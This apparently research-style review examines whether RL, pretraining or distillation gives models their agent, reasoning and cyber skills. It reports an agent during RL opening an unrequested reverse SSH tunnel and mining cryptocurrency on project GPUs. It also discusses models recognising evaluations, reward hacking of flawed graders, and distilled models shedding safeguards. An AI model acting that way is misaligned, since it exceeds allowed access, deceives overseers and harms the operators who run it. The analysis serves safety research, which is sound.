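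Experiments on models with up to 30 billion parameters have found similar results. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. On chains of three problems, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4 percent after RL on pairs, compared with 58.5 percent after RL on separate problems. This shows that practice in combining problems helps large models too. It doesn't rule out that the base model already had the ability, because the scores are averages over eight attempts and don't measure what the model could solve given many attempts.

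*Select and Improve* (2026) challenges Yuan and colleagues most directly. Its models learned to evaluate and invert functions over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When the SFT data included some two-part problems, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the models knew every part. It isn't clear why Yuan's model could manage without such examples, but it was an instruction-tuned Llama and may have learned about nested functions from ordinary code.

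RL also seems limited in what kinds of new problems it can teach models to solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After RL, it fully solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a perfectly periodic path. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same failure in mathematics, and finds that RL on separate skills usually didn't teach models to combine them.

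Nobody appears to have repeated the 0.1 and 1 percent exposure test on a model of realistic size. The open experiments used far less RL than frontier developers may now use. Shao and colleagues limited their hypothesis about sharpening to the scale of open-source training. RL on long tasks with tools raises further questions because the model also learns from what its tools return.

### What this could mean for hazardous abilities

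What follows is inference, since none of these teams worked with dangerous material.

Sharpening alone can make a model much more dangerous, especially when its attempts are hard to test. Suppose a base model writes a working exploit once in 500 attempts. An attacker with a test machine can run all 500, so RL mostly saves time. Testing 500 versions of a laboratory protocol is much harder, so going from one success in 500 to one in two would matter far more in biology, even if RL had created no new ability.

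The exposure result raises a problem for data filtering. If RL can build on even a trace of a subject in the corpus, a model trained on imperfectly filtered data could seem ignorant before RL and be capable afterwards. The size of that trace matters. The keyword search in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 8.4 percent of pretraining documents and caught 98 percent of the relevant ones in a labelled test. By a rough calculation, if half of the flagged documents were relevant, the ones it missed would make up a little under 0.1 percent of the corpus, which is close to the level at which RL failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

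The experiment used only one size of corpus, which makes this result less reassuring. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 10 million tokens, but in the 15.1 trillion tokens of the largest K2 model, it is about 15 billion. If RL needs a certain number of examples rather than a certain share of the corpus, a very small share could be enough for a frontier model.

However, settings A and B differed only in their stories, so the model already knew all the arithmetic and needed just enough exposure to connect it to new words. Practice at reasoning may not supply a missing fact about a pathogen. Half of the RL problems also came from setting B, so the closest parallel would be a developer who trains a filtered model on problems in the subject that the filter removed. RL on ordinary biology could be similar enough to have some effect. Researchers could check this by running the same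 harmless biology RL on the filtered and unfiltered versions of the public *Deep Ignorance* models and repeating the tests of proxy knowledge.

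## Do autonomous agent skills come from reinforcement learning or from earlier stages?

Models already have most of the skills an autonomous agent needs, at least in rough form, before reinforcement learning (RL). RL then makes agents more reliable and changes how often they use each skill. There is little evidence that RL can give an agent an ability it completely lacked.

Agent skill has several parts, which needn't all come from the same stage:

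- Planning is working out which steps a task needs, and using the result of one step to choose the next.
- Calling tools means picking a suitable tool and writing a valid command for it.
- Recovering from errors means finishing the task even though a command has failed.
- Checking one's own work includes running tests or reading back a record after changing it.
- Persisting means continuing until the task is done, without giving up early or repeating the same action.

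### Base models can already act as agents

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* describes tests of six open base models on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers gave each model the first few steps of another model's session and let it continue the record as ordinary text. In one of the two harnesses, the base models fixed 7 to 38 percent of the bugs on a single attempt and 23 to 59 percent within eight attempts. The best model fixed only 82 of the 500 bugs on all eight attempts, and two models fixed none on all eight.

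These base models may have trained on agent traces during mid-training, so their scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining. In the checkpoint comparison described earlier, the researchers' own 30-billion-parameter model fixed about 10 percent of the bugs before the stage that introduced agent traces and longer inputs, and about 31 percent by the end of base training. The borrowed first steps came from an instruction-tuned model, so the test provides little evidence about whether a base model can plan the start of a task.

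### Calling tools

Developers usually teach tool calls by example and then use RL to make the model call tools more effectively. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) studied this on Countdown, the arithmetic game described earlier, with a calculator as the tool. They first fine-tuned a model on worked examples that included calculator calls, then used RL to reward only correct final answers. With one of their RL methods, the average number of calls rose from below one per attempt to about one.

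The paper's best RL method raised accuracy on the first attempt from 35.8 to 66.0 percent. With 16 attempts, accuracy rose only from 73.7 to 76.6 percent. The model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Many researchers have found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning.

RL can also fail if the model has trained on the examples too little or too much. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes RL on a 30-billion-parameter model from three SFT checkpoints, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples. Training eventually collapsed from the first and last, so the team used the middle one. According to the team, the early checkpoint hadn't learned enough about using tools, while the late one had also learned errors from the examples, which RL then amplified.

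Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a model use tools more often without making it more skilled. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that ordinary agent RL led models to make more and more unnecessary tool calls, even when they could have answered from memory. A modified training method cut the number of calls by 18 percent and slightly improved accuracy, so the extra calls reflected a habit that RL had strengthened.

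### Planning a chain of searches

Zhai and colleagues make the most direct claim that RL expands what agents can do. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of tool use. Varying k and T separately shows how much an agent gains from more attempts and how much it gains from longer interaction. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so in principle it needs two searches within a single attempt, however many attempts it gets.

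The team trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with SFT and another with RL, both on the same 200 problems. The agent could search a set of ten paragraphs for each question. The table shows results on 100 new questions designed to need chained searches.

| Model | Solved within 64 attempts, one round | Solved within 64 attempts, five rounds | Average success per attempt, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
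| Starting model | 67 | 77 | 36.3% |
| After SFT | 54 | 73 | 27.4% |
| After RL | 71 | 81 | 33.5% |

RL's five gains and one loss against the starting model, mentioned earlier, are weak evidence of expansion. If neither model were better, each of the six questions would be equally likely to favour either one. Under that assumption, a sign test gives a probability of 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶, or about 0.22, for a split at least as uneven as five to one in either direction. An RL checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved 78 questions, only one more than the starting model.

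The comparison between RL and SFT is stronger. Only the RL model solved nine of the questions, and only the SFT model solved one, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰, or about 0.02. But the team did only one full training run with each method, and the test doesn't account for how much the results might vary between runs.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one result to the different learning signals, because both models trained on the same problems. But RL also involved much more training. It took about 55 hours and used 16,000 of the model's own attempts, while SFT took about 12 minutes and used one scripted session per problem. The scripts also made the SFT model's searches much more uniform. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model. Better or more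 varied examples might have avoided some of the loss.

The single-round results are another problem for the claim. The starting model solved 67 of the questions with at most one search, so most of the questions didn't require chained searches. The RL model led by four questions with one round and by the same margin with five. If RL had mainly improved the planning of chained searches, that lead should have grown when the model could chain them.

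Based on the team's own analysis, RL seems to have improved how the model used what it found. The starting model could predict the RL model's search queries fairly well, but its reasoning about the results less well. On all five questions that only the RL model solved, the starting model had found a useful first paragraph but failed to use it to choose the right second search. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as "reweighting" strategies that the model already had, which is closer to sharpening than their headline claim suggests.

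Their "base" model was also Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so its 77 correct answers can't show what pretraining supplied, and the experiment can't show what RL would do to a true base model. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that RL has largely failed to push models past the limits of their base models. It attributes this to the enormous number of possible actions, scarce rewards and the fact that models learn from their own attempts.

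### Checking work and recovering from errors

In *OPENFORGE RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined what RL adds after SFT. They built OpenForgeRL, a system that trains agents inside the same harnesses people use to run them. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on 892 successful sessions from a stronger model, then trained it with RL on 343 everyday office tasks, such as reading email or updating a support ticket. The table gives scores on ClawEval, a test of similar tasks, with its standard harness and with Codex, a more complex one made by OpenAI.

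| Training | All 3 attempts succeed, standard harness | At least 1 of 3 succeeds, standard harness | At least 1 of 3 succeeds, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 39.8% | 18.6% |
| SFT | 21.7% | 52.1% | 35.4% |
| SFT and RL | 31.7% | 55.9% | 51.5% |

In the standard harness, SFT did more to increase the share of tasks the model could solve at least once, while RL did more to make it succeed on every attempt. In Codex, however, RL raised the share of tasks solved at least once by 16 points, about as much as SFT did. Three attempts per task are too few to show that the model couldn't solve those tasks before RL. One possible reason for the difference between harnesses is that a malformed tool call could end a Codex session, so formatting tool calls correctly might have been enough to make many more attempts succeed.

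The team also compared the agents' behaviour before and after RL. In a third harness, the share of tool calls that went to a general command line fell from 22.6 to 13.9 percent, as the model chose specialised tools more often. In Codex, RL made the model more likely to read back a record after changing it, and to use every service a long task required. The model was rewarded only for completing tasks, so it probably checked its work more often because checking helped it succeed.

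RL also improved recovery from errors, but this remained the weakest skill Yu and colleagues measured. They measured it as the share of tasks the agent still solved after at least one failed command. That share can rise because the agent gets better at the tasks, even if it responds to errors no better than before. They suspect that recovery needs dedicated training data.

The developers of ROME, an open agent model based on Qwen3, tried to supply such data before RL. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), they trained it on about 300 billion tokens of agent sessions written by stronger models, including sessions in which the agent corrected a failure. During SFT, they also excluded any step that caused an error from the loss, so that the model could learn from the repair without learning to imitate the mistake.

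### Persisting

A long task can fail at any step, so small improvements in per-step reliability can greatly raise the chance of finishing it. If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and any failure ends the attempt, the agent finishes about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes about 61 percent of the time. If it succeeds on 95 percent of steps but recovers from half of its failures, it finishes about 28 percent of the time. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows how sharpening and error recovery can turn an agent that rarely finishes a task into a useful or dangerous one.

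Base models often lack persistence even when they have the other skills. Some of the six base models tested tried to submit their work before changing any source file, and others got stuck repeating the same command. The researchers gave each model one hint for each kind of failure, so the reported scores partly overstate how well base models persist without help.

An agent also needs to know when to stop. Zhai and colleagues included questions that could be answered with two separate searches. On these, raising the limit from two rounds to five cut the starting model's success per attempt from 31.6 to 18.6 percent. The RL model's success fell only from 29.9 to 27.8 percent, and the SFT model's from 41.0 to 39.8 percent. Both kinds of training prevented most of the drop, so this skill doesn't seem to depend on RL. The starting model showed no such drop on the chained questions.

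### Unsanctioned actions during ROME's training

Some agents have done things during RL that nobody asked for or rewarded. While the ROME team was running agents on its training tasks, a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including probes of the internal network and what looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attack, but the alerts recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions itself.

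In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside computer. Because this kind of connection is made from inside the network, it can let someone outside send commands in, even if a firewall blocks incoming connections. The agent also used some of the project's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts didn't ask for either action, and the tasks didn't require them.

The team describes these actions as side effects of RL. That is plausible, but the team doesn't report how often the actions occurred or how the model behaved before RL. It is also unclear why RL would encourage mining, which had no obvious connection to the reward.

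ROME probably learned the skills behind these actions before RL. Instructions for SSH tunnels and mining software are easy to find on the public web, and ROME's recipe includes a lot of command-line practice before RL. RL may have made the agent more likely to use those skills without being asked. To test both claims, researchers could first ask the pre-RL checkpoint to open a tunnel in an isolated test network. If it succeeded, the skill would predate RL. They could then run the pre-RL and post-RL checkpoints on the original tasks and count how often each opened a tunnel unprompted.

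The team's response also addressed the agent's tendencies. The team built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a chance to finish an edit by changing protected system files, and created example sessions that avoided these temptations for later training. Such training may make an agent less likely to take dangerous actions, but it doesn't necessarily remove the ability to take them.

### Does RL teach a model to recognise tests?

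Evaluation awareness means recognising that a situation is probably a test rather than real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. The increase could mean that the model had become better at spotting tests, or that it had always spotted them and had begun to mention it more often.

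Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried to separate recognizing an evaluation from mentioning it, using Olmo 3 checkpoints from each training stage. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt had the model supposedly talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the two versions to get a direction for "evaluation", then checked whether this direction separated real conversations from questions in standard tests.

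It did so to some extent in the base models, and better after SFT. Later stages hardly changed the direction. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers in which an AI judge found any sign of awareness kept rising after SFT. It was 0.9 percent in the base model, 3.4 percent after SFT, 3.8 percent after preference tuning and 6.1 percent in the final Think model, which had also been through RL. Nearly all of the increase was in signs that the judge rated weak or ambiguous. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share was slightly lower in the final version than after SFT.

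These results suggest that some ability to recognise tests comes before RL, and that later training mostly affects whether the model expresses it. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in the "evaluation" direction, it mentioned being tested more often, and this effect grew with each training stage. But the internal measure poorly predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test. The separation could also partly reflect differences in style between ordinary conversations and test questions.

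For the OpenAI run, researchers could show checkpoints from before and after RL the same mixture of real and test sessions and ask which were tests. Equal accuracy would suggest that RL changed the model's tendency rather than its ability to recognise tests. The answer also affects other comparisons between training stages, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

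## What does distillation pass from one model to another?

Distillation mostly passes on what appears in the teacher model's outputs. This can include reasoning skill that the student did not learn through its own RL. But a student often matches its teacher on the kind of task it trained on and does worse on harder ones, and it usually doesn't learn knowledge that never appears in the teacher's outputs.

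### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest form of distillation is SFT on answers generated by the teacher model. The developer needs only the text of those answers, which any customer of the teacher's owner can collect.

A developer who can also see the teacher's output probabilities gets more information from the same text. If the teacher gives "river" 50 percent and "stream" 40 percent, a written answer shows only the word it picked, while the probabilities show that the other was nearly as good. At each position, the student minimises

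−Σ_v p_T(v) log p_S(v),

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v.

Both methods usually train the student on text it didn't write. When it later makes a mistake of its own, it may be in a situation that the training text never covered. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the attempt. The teacher then computes its own probabilities for each next token, given what the student has written so far. The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence,

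Σ_v p_S(v) log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) ),

which is zero when the two models agree and large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

Unlike RL with a right-or-wrong reward, on-policy distillation grades every token, so the student can learn even from tasks it never solves.

On-policy distillation is less good at teaching steps that the student almost never takes. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 50 percent, the student gives it 0.1 percent, and both models give the rest to one other token. The gradient that pushes the student towards the first token is about 0.007 under the reverse KL loss, compared with about 0.5 under the ordinary probability-matching loss. On-policy distillation should therefore work best when the student can already do roughly what the teacher does.

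### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the best-known case of a student model gaining reasoning skill from a teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, a large reasoning model, chiefly through RL on tasks with checkable answers. It then fine-tuned smaller models from other developers on R1's outputs. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these students included Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which were trained on about 800,000 samples.

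DeepSeek also applied large-scale RL directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports average scores across four reasoning tests of 71.6 for the distilled model and 58.5 for the RL-trained model. The distilled model scored higher on all four, by 3 to 26 points. It learned by imitating R1's written answers, although R1 had needed RL to produce answers of that quality.

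The averages don't show whether the Qwen base model could have solved the same problems in hundreds of attempts, so distillation may have made some existing skills more reliable as well as adding new ones. A longer RL run might also have narrowed the gap, though DeepSeek believes small models would need enormous computing power and might still not catch up. Mistral, a French developer, found a much smaller difference in a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model, 60.7 for distillation and 58.9 for RL. The advantage of distillation evidently depends on the teacher and on how good the RL is.

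Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They used on-policy distillation to teach Qwen3-8B mathematics, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The student reached 99.3 percent of the teacher's score on tests similar to the training problems. On competition problems, however, it scored 3 points lower than before distillation, even though the teacher was generally better at them.

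Much of the contrast may come from the students' different starting points. R1's Qwen students had little or no long-form reasoning before distillation. Qwen3-8B could already reason at length, so it had less room to improve and more existing ability that narrow training could damage. It was probably a distilled model itself, since Qwen3's developers treat distillation as the standard way to train their smaller models.

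### Training specialists and combining them

Developers also use distillation to combine several models of the same size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline with these steps:

1. DeepSeek pretrains a base model. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and saw 33 trillion tokens.
2. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent work or instruction following, the team fine-tunes a separate model on good examples.
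3. Each of these models then goes through RL with tasks and rewards from its own domain. The team also trains separate specialists for shorter and longer reasoning.
4. A single student attempts tasks from all the domains and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities on its own attempts.

More than ten teachers take part in the last step. The student minimises a weighted sum of its divergences from them,

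L(θ) = Σ_i w_i · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_i),

where π_θ is the student, π_i is specialist i and w_i is that specialist's weight. A cheaper version compares the two models only on the token that the student actually wrote. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so it compares their probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000.

This step replaced mixed RL, which DeepSeek used to train its previous model on all the domains together. The company says distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed RL or with merging the specialists' weights. The K2 Team, by contrast, merged the weights of its five RL experts.

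DeepSeek trains its specialists with task rewards and trains the student on the specialists' probabilities. Suppose the coding specialist discovers a better way to find software flaws during RL and the student picks it up. Comparing the student's checkpoints would correctly show that it gained the skill during distillation, but not that the skill came from the specialist's RL run. Because the specialist would have the skill first, and perhaps in a stronger form, a developer worried about theft or internal misuse would need to test the specialists as well as the model it releases.

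### How much of the teacher's skill arrives?

Wang and colleagues first studied this with Zhang and colleagues' small synthetic pipeline. They pretrained the teacher on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with RL on problems with 11 to 14. The student started from the same pretrained model and learned from the teacher on the same harder problems. It gained 93 to 96 percent of the teacher's improvement on those problems, and 76 to 86 percent on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on.

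They then trained Qwen3-8B with RL on three mathematics datasets, one at a time, and distilled each resulting specialist (the teacher) back into the original model (the student). On the easier tests, the students averaged 97 percent of their teachers' scores. On competition problems, the teachers scored 11.4 points below the original model and the students scored 8.6 points below it.

Part of that drop comes from how the team sorted the tests. It counted a test as familiar only if all three RL teachers kept at least about 97 percent of the original model's score, so the unfamiliar group contained tests on which at least one teacher had got worse. The experiment with Qwen3-32B is better evidence, because that teacher hadn't lost the skill the student failed to pick up.

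Combining skills from different teachers was harder still. One student learned coding from one teacher and the use of long inputs from another. It improved on every test of the individual skills, but on coding tasks with long inputs it stayed at about its original level, below both teachers. Across three such combinations, the students scored 18 to 24 percent below the best teacher.

Distillation doesn't always leave these gaps. When Wang and colleagues used both a more capable teacher and broader data, the loss on harder problems disappeared. Someone who distills a dangerous skill from a narrow set of examples might get a model that handles those examples well but fails on a new target. A larger and more varied set could fix this. A test of the teacher is therefore a poor guide to what the student can do, since it could overestimate or underestimate the student's abilities.

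### Suppressed knowledge can stay behind

If a student learns from outputs, a developer could try to remove dangerous knowledge by suppressing it in the teacher's outputs and then training a new student on them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. A little fine-tuning easily reverses ordinary unlearning, and they found the same weakness even in the ideal case of a model trained to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information.

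The result changed when the student started from random weights. It learned the wanted behaviour by imitating the suppressed teacher, without acquiring the unwanted capability. The student's starting weights evidently matter as much as the teacher's outputs. Those outputs don't supply the knowledge behind the capability, so a fresh student doesn't acquire it, whereas a student that already has the knowledge can learn to act as if it doesn't.

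Starting a frontier model from random weights would mean repeating much of its training. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called UNDO. It adds noise to a copy of the suppressed model's weights, then distils the suppressed model into that copy. UNDO also made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP, the benchmark whose biology questions O'Brien and colleagues used.

Most students outside such experiments have already been pretrained. R1's students, for example, were pretrained Qwen and Llama models. Training such a student on teacher outputs that contain no dangerous biology would not remove what it had learned about the subject from its own pretraining corpus.

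### Traits can pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a student on those numbers. The student then sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, although the data never mention them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

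The effect depends on the two models sharing a starting point. A short calculation shows why that could matter. Let both models start with weights θ₀, and suppose further training gave the teacher a trait by moving its weights to θ₀ + εΔ, where ε is small. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about εJΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights move by ηεJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

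Δ · (ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So the step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. If the two models start with different weights, there is no reason to expect this, because the same weight has a different function in each network. The argument covers only one small step, and it applies loosely at best to the cat experiment, where the teacher got its trait from a prompt, not a change in its weights.

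The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may matter less when developers train all of a model's weights. A fondness for cats is also a tendency rather than a skill, but harmless-looking outputs can pass on hazardous skills too, so screening the training text for dangerous subjects doesn't guarantee a harmless student model.

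Specialist and student models trained from the same base model share a starting point by design. When a company trains its own model on a competitor's outputs, the two models usually don't share one, so the company's model would have to gain skills from the content of those outputs.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

In 2026, American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. DeepSeek had not commented publicly when the article appeared.

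In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from its Claude models. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three had responded by publication.

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger distillation campaign between 22 April and 5 June (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Anthropic also warned in the letter that Chinese companies could reach the advanced cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner as a result. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and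 Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. A former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime told them that the allegations were meant to hold back China's progress.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use |
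| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies claim that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

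On 9 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

Also in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven China-based labs since February. According to the company, some labs bought transcripts of other people's Claude conversations from resellers, and some rerouted their own users' requests to Claude without telling those users.

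#### How much could the accused companies have gained?

The volumes of exchanges with Claude are large enough to matter. R1's Qwen students gained their reasoning skill from about 800,000 samples. Alibaba's alleged total is 36 times that number, and DeepSeek's is less than a fifth of it. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek selected R1's samples carefully, and many of the exchanges with Claude may have been useless for training.

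The accusers' figures don't measure how much any finished model improved. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. But it competes with the accused companies, and it cited the campaigns in its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's outputs, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models.

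Another problem with the agencies' account of DeepSeek is that it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. R1 may still have drawn on other American models on the list, in which case part of the skill it passed to its student models came from them.

Some of the alleged uses would leave little of Claude's text in the student's training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, in effect using it to supply the rewards for RL. It also says distillers collect tens of thousands of tasks for use in RL. A search for copied answers could miss both, and the resulting skill would appear in the developer's records as one that emerged from its own RL.

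Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, because a company collecting useful answers has little reason to keep refusals in its training data. The student model could then gain much of the teacher's skill but refuse far fewer harmful requests. The targets in the table are general skills in coding and agent work, which could help with cyberattacks but don't include expert knowledge of weapons.

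### Looking for the origin in another model's training

A distilled model's capability can come from two training stages. The student's fine-tuning introduced the capability if the student would lack it without the teacher's outputs. The teacher's RL is also a source if the teacher would have lacked the capability without RL, even though that RL did not update the student's weights.

The teacher's developer could test whether a skill depends on the teacher's RL by distilling checkpoints from before and after RL into identical students, with the same prompts and the same number of tokens. If only the student distilled from the later checkpoint gained the skill, the skill would depend on RL. An outsider with only the finished teacher couldn't run this test.

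A teacher model may itself have learned from other models. The largest K2 model had two main teachers. One, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had learned from its own RL specialists. The other was Kimi K3, which the NSA, CISA and FBI allege Moonshot trained on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If the agencies are right, some of the K2 model's skills may have originated in training at Anthropic. Even if the K2 Team published every session it used, it might still be unable to say which stage of which model's training first produced a given skill.

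## Where did the cyber skills of 2026 models come from?

The cyber skills of the strongest 2026 models probably come in large part from general training in coding and agent work. That training seems to be enough to make a model good at finding software flaws, but it is much less clear that it explains exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and opened only to selected organisations, largely because of its cyber skills.

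### Anthropic's account

"We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Anthropic wrote of the model's cyber skills, as quoted by the news site Claw Times. The company described them as a consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted access programme, also attributes them to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". On another page, Anthropic says this is because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its vulnerabilities.

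Anthropic said only that it didn't explicitly train the model for these capabilities. Some summaries go further. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company didn't train the model on security-related tasks. But a set of coding tasks could include security flaws to repair without anyone intending to train a model to attack systems, and a broad web corpus is bound to contain a lot of writing about security.

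Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes training on public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by "substantial" post-training. It doesn't specify which tasks the RL included, so it doesn't settle where the model's cyber skills came from.

### The case for deliberate security training

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued on his blog in April 2026 that Anthropic had probably used RL to train the model directly on cyberattacks. He calls the argument highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

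He thinks cyberattacks suit RL very well. Open-source software provides an enormous number of practice targets, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than producing one. Anthropic already had isolated test environments for training coding agents, and it had experience with cyber tasks from its safety tests. A model that codes well would succeed often enough at the start for RL to have something to reward.

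Millidge thinks the scores fit this explanation too. Mythos Preview improved hugely in cyber, substantially in software engineering, and less in most other areas. He expects larger pretraining runs to bring broad, modest gains, and says a spike in one skill usually means the developer built training tasks for it. He doesn't mention Anthropic's denial in his post, though, so he gives no reason to disbelieve it.

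Other writers have suggested different causes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, is not surprised that Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend, because it is larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. uberdavid, in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, suggests that the skills could come from RL coding tasks, which often have flawed graders. A model can earn rewards by exploiting those flaws, and enough of this could teach it to look for weaknesses in any system, even if nobody gave it a security task. The post includes no experiment to support this idea.

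These causes could all have contributed, but each leads to a different expectation:

| Suggested cause | What we should see if it was the main one |
|---|---|
| General gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy | Models that code equally well are about equally good at cyber tasks, with or without security practice |
| RL on security tasks | Models that code equally well differ, depending on whether they had security practice |
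| A larger model | The larger model leads even when both have the same post-training |
| RL on coding tasks with flawed graders | Repairing the graders makes the model worse at cyber tasks |

### How large was the jump?

The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete challenges at this level before April 2025.

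The institute's other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The averages better show how much the skill changed, because small gains at each step can add up to a much higher chance of finishing a long attack.

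The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that its performance against well-defended ones is unknown.

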